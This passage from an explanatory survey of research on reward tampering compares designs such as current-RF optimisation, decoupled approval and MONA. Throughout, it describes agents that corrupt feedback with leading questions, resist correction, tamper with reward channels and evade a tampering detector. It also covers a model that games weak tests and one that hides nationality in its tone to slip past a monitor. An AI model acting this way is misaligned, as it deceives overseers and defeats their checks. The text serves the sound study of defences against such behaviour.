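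The paper-clip robot from earlier shows how much the choice matters. It can make 10 paper clips or 4 pencils, and there is a 0.2 probability that its supervisor wants paper clips. A neutral question gets a true answer, while a leading question gets the answer "paper clips" 95% of the time. Suppose the predictor treats every answer as true, and the default policy is to ask the neutral question.

| Predictor that scores the plan | No question | Neutral question | Leading question |
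|---|---|---|---|
| As it will be | 3.2 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| As it is now, if the robot ignores later changes of plan | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| As it is now, if the robot allows for later changes of plan | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| As it would have been under the default policy | 3.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

With the future predictor, the robot asks the leading question. With the present predictor, it gains nothing from either a misleading answer or a true one. In the third row it prefers not to ask, because the answer "paper clips" would make it switch to a product that the present predictor values at 2 points instead of 3.2. The robot prefers the honest question only in the last row, where a true answer is its best evidence of what it would have heard under the default policy.

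Scoring plans with the future predictor does have an advantage. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that has worked out that people object to stealing, although its predictor has not learned this yet. If the agent scores plans with the present predictor, it will steal until somebody corrects it, whereas with the future predictor it can foresee the correction and may never start.

One way to keep this advantage without the incentive to corrupt data is to make the predictor part of the agent's own beliefs. The predictor then discounts the answer to a leading question, as the more intelligent predictor described earlier does. A less demanding alternative is a test that compares the predictor's current belief with the belief the agent expects it to hold after a plan, and forbids the plan if the two differ. This test allows the neutral question, because the expected probability of "paper clips"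 stays at 20%, but forbids the leading question, which would raise it to 95%. However, if the robot already knew that the supervisor wanted pencils, it could predict that the neutral question would lower the probability to zero, so the test would forbid that question too.

The counterfactual version needs neither of these devices, but the agent has to simulate the default policy's feedback as well as its own plans. It also learns only what that feedback would cover. If the default policy includes no questions about the colour of the paper clips, the robot can't use an answer about colour.

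None of the three choices removes the indirect incentive to tamper. For example, a robot might unplug the router to plug in its vacuum cleaner, which also cuts off complaints. To address this, Everitt and Hutter recommend feedback about situations other than the present one, including past and hypothetical ones. If an owner can say from another room that unplugging the router is bad, the predictor can compare the lack of complaints with that statement.

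### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues developed the first choice into a design they call current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code. A standard agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function installed at that time. A current-RF agent choosing at time $k$ instead maximises

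$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ changes. When the agent simulates stepping on a tile that makes rocks valuable, it scores the resulting pile of rocks with the reward function it had before the step, so it gains nothing from the step.

The function may still change for other reasons, and then the agent's plans change with it. The agent may push rocks into the goal area for a while and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a man who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling them at the last moment.

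In one version of the design, the agent takes such reversals into account. If it expects its future self to undo its work, it has a reason to prevent the change to its reward function, and so to avoid anyone who would correct that function. Everitt and Hutter warn that it could do this by incapacitating the people who supply the feedback. The design removes the agent's incentive to improve the reward function from its own point of view, but gives it an incentive to preserve the function, including any mistakes.

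The other version plans on the false assumption that its present reward function will govern all its later actions. Because it ignores the effect of a correction, it has no reason to prevent or seek one. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or from outsiders who want to alter it. And it may build helper programs that resist correction, since it ignores only changes to itself.

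Whether an agent takes later corrections into account may depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard methods, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so its estimates can include the effects of a later correction. Q-learning estimates the value as if the best available action will follow, so it may ignore corrections even if no one designed it to.

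The guarantees also depend on three assumptions about the reward function. First, it must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, the reward function must score states of the world rather than its own future settings. Third, for the version that plans around corrections, the reward function must carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

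### Learning the intended reward

An agent that ignores corrections until they arrive can't prepare for them. The alternative is an uninfluenceable learning process, in which the agent can discover the right reward function but can't influence which one is right. Everitt and colleagues examine two kinds of uninfluenceable process.

A *direct learning* agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it never observes, and treats what the user says or does as evidence about that reward. The best-known example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016. The agent can gain from better evidence but not from falsified evidence, because falsifying the evidence doesn't change what the user wants.

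The weak point is the rule for interpreting the evidence. The agent never sees the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how often the user's statements match it, and the designers have to supply the rule. Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that the user wants rocks rather than diamonds, and the user says "diamonds". If the rule treats such statements as right 95% of the time, the agent's probability for diamonds rises to 68% and it switches to delivering diamonds. If the rule treats them as right only 60% of the time, the probability rises to 14% and the agent keeps delivering rocks.

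A *counterfactual* agent avoids this problem by predicting which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a safe policy, and maximising that one. It can learn to make this prediction from ordinary experience of how users respond, provided they respond the same way in the real and imagined cases. But it will ignore a valid correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, for example because the problem arose only from what the agent actually did.

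The table compares the four agents in the world of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function at first wrongly favours rocks and the user corrects it if the agent visits.

| Design | What it does in the grid | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning around changes | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and delivers rocks | A reward function that acts only through the agent, scores only states, and carries no information about the world | Resists correction |
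| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and delivers diamonds once corrected | A reward function that acts only through the agent and scores only states | Doesn't seek correction or protect its reward function |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then delivers diamonds | A correct rule for interpreting what users say and do | May ignore valid updates or press people for information |
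| Counterfactual reward | Predicts that a visit would have led to a reward for diamonds, and delivers them | A good safe policy, and a reliable model of how users respond | May ignore valid updates or press people for information, and needs extra computation |

The second agent succeeds partly because of the layout. Its direct route to the rocks passes the user, so it receives the correction before it can do the wrong thing. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent's objective would give it no reason to go there.

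The drawback in the last two rows could be more serious than it sounds, because an agent that wants information about people's preferences might forcefully interrogate them. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns about the intended reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch it off, and the agent has no reason to resist.

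### Leaving out chosen paths

All of these designs protect the reward function. Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, can protect any part of the world that the designers name, such as a user's political beliefs or the market price of a share. Let $Z$ be that part, $\bar a$ a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the way $Z$ would have developed after the default action. The agent scores an action $a$ by

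$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\; Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

where $U$ is the total reward. Everything except $Z$ responds to the action as usual. Rewards that the agent could earn only by changing $Z$ drop out of the calculation.

Their simplest experiment has an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, finds that pushing gains it nothing, and takes the long route.

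In a second version, the agent made a random move 10% of the time. If it happened to push the person in, it took the short way, because the path was now clear. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, and for most tasks it probably is. But it also shows that the guarantee is narrow, because the objective removes the agent's reason to push someone into the river without giving it a reason to pull them out.

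Ward and colleagues contrast this approach with impact penalties. An agent that is penalized whenever a user's preferences depart from a baseline has a reason to keep them there, perhaps by discouraging new interests. The path-specific agent has no reason to influence them in either direction.

Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated recommender system to show how the agent can still change people's preferences as a side effect. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and they assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see. They tried three baselines for the users' preferences: frozen at their starting values, as they would develop under random recommendations, and as they would develop if each user slowly came to like their favourite topic even more. All three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy,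 but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

The calculation also needs a causal model of how the protected part would have developed. Experiments alone can't supply that model, except for effects within a single time step. This is manageable in a simulator. If the protected part is a real person's beliefs, designers would have to estimate how those beliefs would have developed, though they can observe the person's state of mind only in part.

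Farquhar and colleagues show that several other designs are special cases of theirs. Freezing the current reward function amounts to using a fixed baseline, and the counterfactual agent's safe policy is a default policy. They argue that these designs therefore also require side effects to be harmless, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

The designs so far need an agent that plans with an explicit model, or at least designers who have one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, looked for something that would work with ordinary trial-and-error training. Their method asks the evaluator about actions instead of outcomes. The evaluator's approval, $\delta(s,k)$, expresses how good it would be to take action $k$ in situation $s$, all later consequences included. At each step:

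1. The agent observes the situation $s$.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy, an action $a$ to take and an action $k$ to ask about.
3. It takes $a$, which may tamper with the channel that carries the feedback.
4. The evaluator gives approval for $k$, and the agent receives this approval plus whatever error $c$ the tampering has introduced.
5. The training procedure makes $k$ more or less likely in proportion to the number received. It doesn't reinforce $a$.

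Suppose an agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to every score. Without the added points, the evaluator would give working 1 and pressing 0. The agent currently does each half the time. If it asks about the action it has just taken, it receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. If the action it asks about is instead drawn independently of the action it takes, it presses the button during half of the questions about each action. This adds 5 on average to both scores, so working averages 6 and pressing averages 5. Working keeps the one-point lead it would have if the button did not change scores.

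The general proof assumes that the error is *additive and query-independent*, meaning that tampering adds the same amount whatever the question was about. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

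The error depends on $a$ and the gradient depends on $k$. Because the two draws are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. The last factor is zero, because

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The corruption cancels on average, however large it is, so the evaluator doesn't have to detect or penalise tampering. In ordinary training, $k$ and $a$ are the same action, so the error and the gradient are correlated and the last term doesn't vanish.

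### Throwing the blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world that stores feedback in physical blocks. The distance between two blocks represents each number, so an agent can change the number by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read was ever more than 10 away from the true feedback.

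| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Reference agent, trained on rewards it can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval for the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval for the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
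| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Imitation of a demonstrator, with secure feedback | 8% | 14.0 |

The reference agent's 6% roughly shows how often an agent with nothing to gain knocks the blocks about. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. The Q-learning version came close, but needed a correction for how often the agent asked about each action. Without it, tampering rose to 19%.

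Penalising tampering can fail because the agent may learn to evade the detector. The detector caught every case of tampering by a separate standard agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

All the approval agents are short-sighted because each step earns only its own approval, and this produced much of the improvement even without decoupling. Agents that requested approval for the action they had taken did not go out of their way to find a block, but they threw one if it lay on their route to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering.

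The comparison with the standard agents favors the approval agents, though, because the simulated evaluator's approval came from the reference agent, which had already learned the task with secure rewards. The approval agents therefore learned from an expert that did not tire over roughly 100 million steps. A human evaluator would know less, answer fewer questions, and have to imagine the results of actions the agent never took.

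### When the errors stop cancelling

The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score specifically for questions about themselves. If the button in the example instead adds 10 only when the question is about pressing it, and the agent presses with probability $p$, then working scores 1 on average and pressing scores $10p$. When $p$ is above 10%, pressing scores higher and each update makes it more common. Below 10%, training still pushes the agent towards work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee holds if such actions are rare enough at each step, but have not proved it.

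In another violation, the button replaces every score with 10. Training still favours working, which leads by $1 - p$ points on average, but the agent learns more slowly the more often it presses the button. If the button's effect is permanent, learning stops altogether. The drug that makes a supervisor approve of anything would have roughly this effect.

Persuasion is harder to deal with because it is usually about something specific. An agent that convinces its evaluator that installing extra monitoring software is wise has raised the score for that action. The difficulty is even more basic for chatbots, because an evaluator has to read a reply to judge it. A flattering reply can therefore influence the evaluator even if the agent never sends it to a user. Drawing the judged reply independently of the sent one doesn't remove this influence, because it comes from the judged reply itself.

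### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied related ideas to language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer, who plays the evaluator's part, scores each step by its immediate merit, $r^I$, plus a forecast of how useful it will be later, $r^A$. Training then chooses each step only by its own score:

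$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn a plan whose first step sets up a trick and whose second step collects the reward, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA passes no reward back from the second step to the first, so the first step has to look useful to the overseer on its own.

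The researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program, and it earned reward if the program passed those tests. Another language model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

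For example, suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9 for validity, and the later program earns 0.5 with thorough tests and 1.0 with easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours easy tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.4. MONA counts only the validity score when rewarding the tests, so both kinds earn 0.9. The result then depends on the model's starting habits and on what the overseer thinks to reward.

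In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from that text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It summarised a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but raised repeated doubts about those of an otherwise identical English applicant, whom it then refused. Its accuracy collapsed when the researchers swapped the nationalities in the test data, which confirmed that it was using nationality to decide. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

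The monitor did not cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still hid it. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera first can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The researchers varied the horizon, the number of future steps that training took into account. Fully short-sighted agents with good forecasts pushed in one box, and agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With poor forecasts, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without tampering.

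### Forecasts that use the outcome

MONA's protection depends on where the overseer's forecast comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and decided on the loan, and the result became the first step's score. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, this time to steer the frozen copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward.

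This conflicts with the delayed ratings that worked for Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant. Delayed ratings reward any plan that ends well by the rater's standards, including plans nobody could have approved in advance. When a customer buys a vacuum cleaner, the outcome is easy to check, and a false first impression is the greater danger. Farquhar and colleagues expect plans nobody could have approved to become the greater danger when people can't follow an agent's strategies. For those agents, they would rather use forecasts and find other ways to improve the judgement of single steps.

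Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a learned model as the overseer. In the data released with the original work, an ordinary agent tampered in 91.5% of episodes, while a MONA agent with perfect forecasts never tampered and did the job properly in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with classifiers trained to recognise intended and tampering behaviour. In the best run, the agent never tampered, but it did the job properly in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so it had barely learned to push a box and had little chance to learn to block the camera. The result therefore leaves open whether a learned overseer would still prevent tampering under full training.

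### What MONA gives up

An agent that learns only what its overseer can foresee will miss good strategies as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it proved to be brilliant. An overseer would have scored it badly, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But where the reward may be wrong, a baffling move that scores well could just as easily be exploiting an error in the reward.

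MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as flattery in a single reply. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the known tests and printed the expected answers. A causal diagram of MONA shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for instance by making the overseer believe that a useless action is useful. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

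Giving the overseer an AI assistant may improve those judgements, but Ward and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. The agent's behaviour still affects its reward through the person's feedback, and the agent now also has a reason to deceive the assistant. Tools that read a model's internal activity don't remove the incentive either, since an agent could get more reward by making its plans hard to read.

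### What developers use today

The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback already resembles MONA, because it scores each reply separately and can't reward a reply for setting up a later one. Developers adopted it because it was simple, and the GPT-4o update showed that scoring replies separately doesn't prevent flattery.

Standard practice is also somewhat like scoring by the present predictor. Developers often keep one reward predictor fixed while the agent trains, then collect new feedback and fit another. Rewards from the second round normally aren't credited to behaviour in the first, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting data for its next predictor. A habit that skews the data can still spread from round to round, as the replies about "AI" did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

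Training for long tasks is moving away from these protections. A coding agent may take dozens of steps and receive a single reward when the tests pass, with every step sharing the credit. MONA was meant to replace this arrangement, which developers mostly protect by keeping the grader out of the agent's reach. Some methods do score individual steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists one that rewards an agent for each successful use of a tool, one that adjusts step scores with hindsight, and others that combine step scores with test results. These methods are mainly meant to help the agent learn faster when final rewards are rare. When a step's score depends on the outcome, the agent can again earn reward for a first move whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand.

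The more elaborate designs have remained in small test worlds. Direct learning and counterfactual rewards need models of people that nobody knows how to build reliably, and Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval only in simulated environments. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. They advised more monitoring first. They made an exception where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, because training against an imperfect monitor selects for behaviour that the monitor misses.
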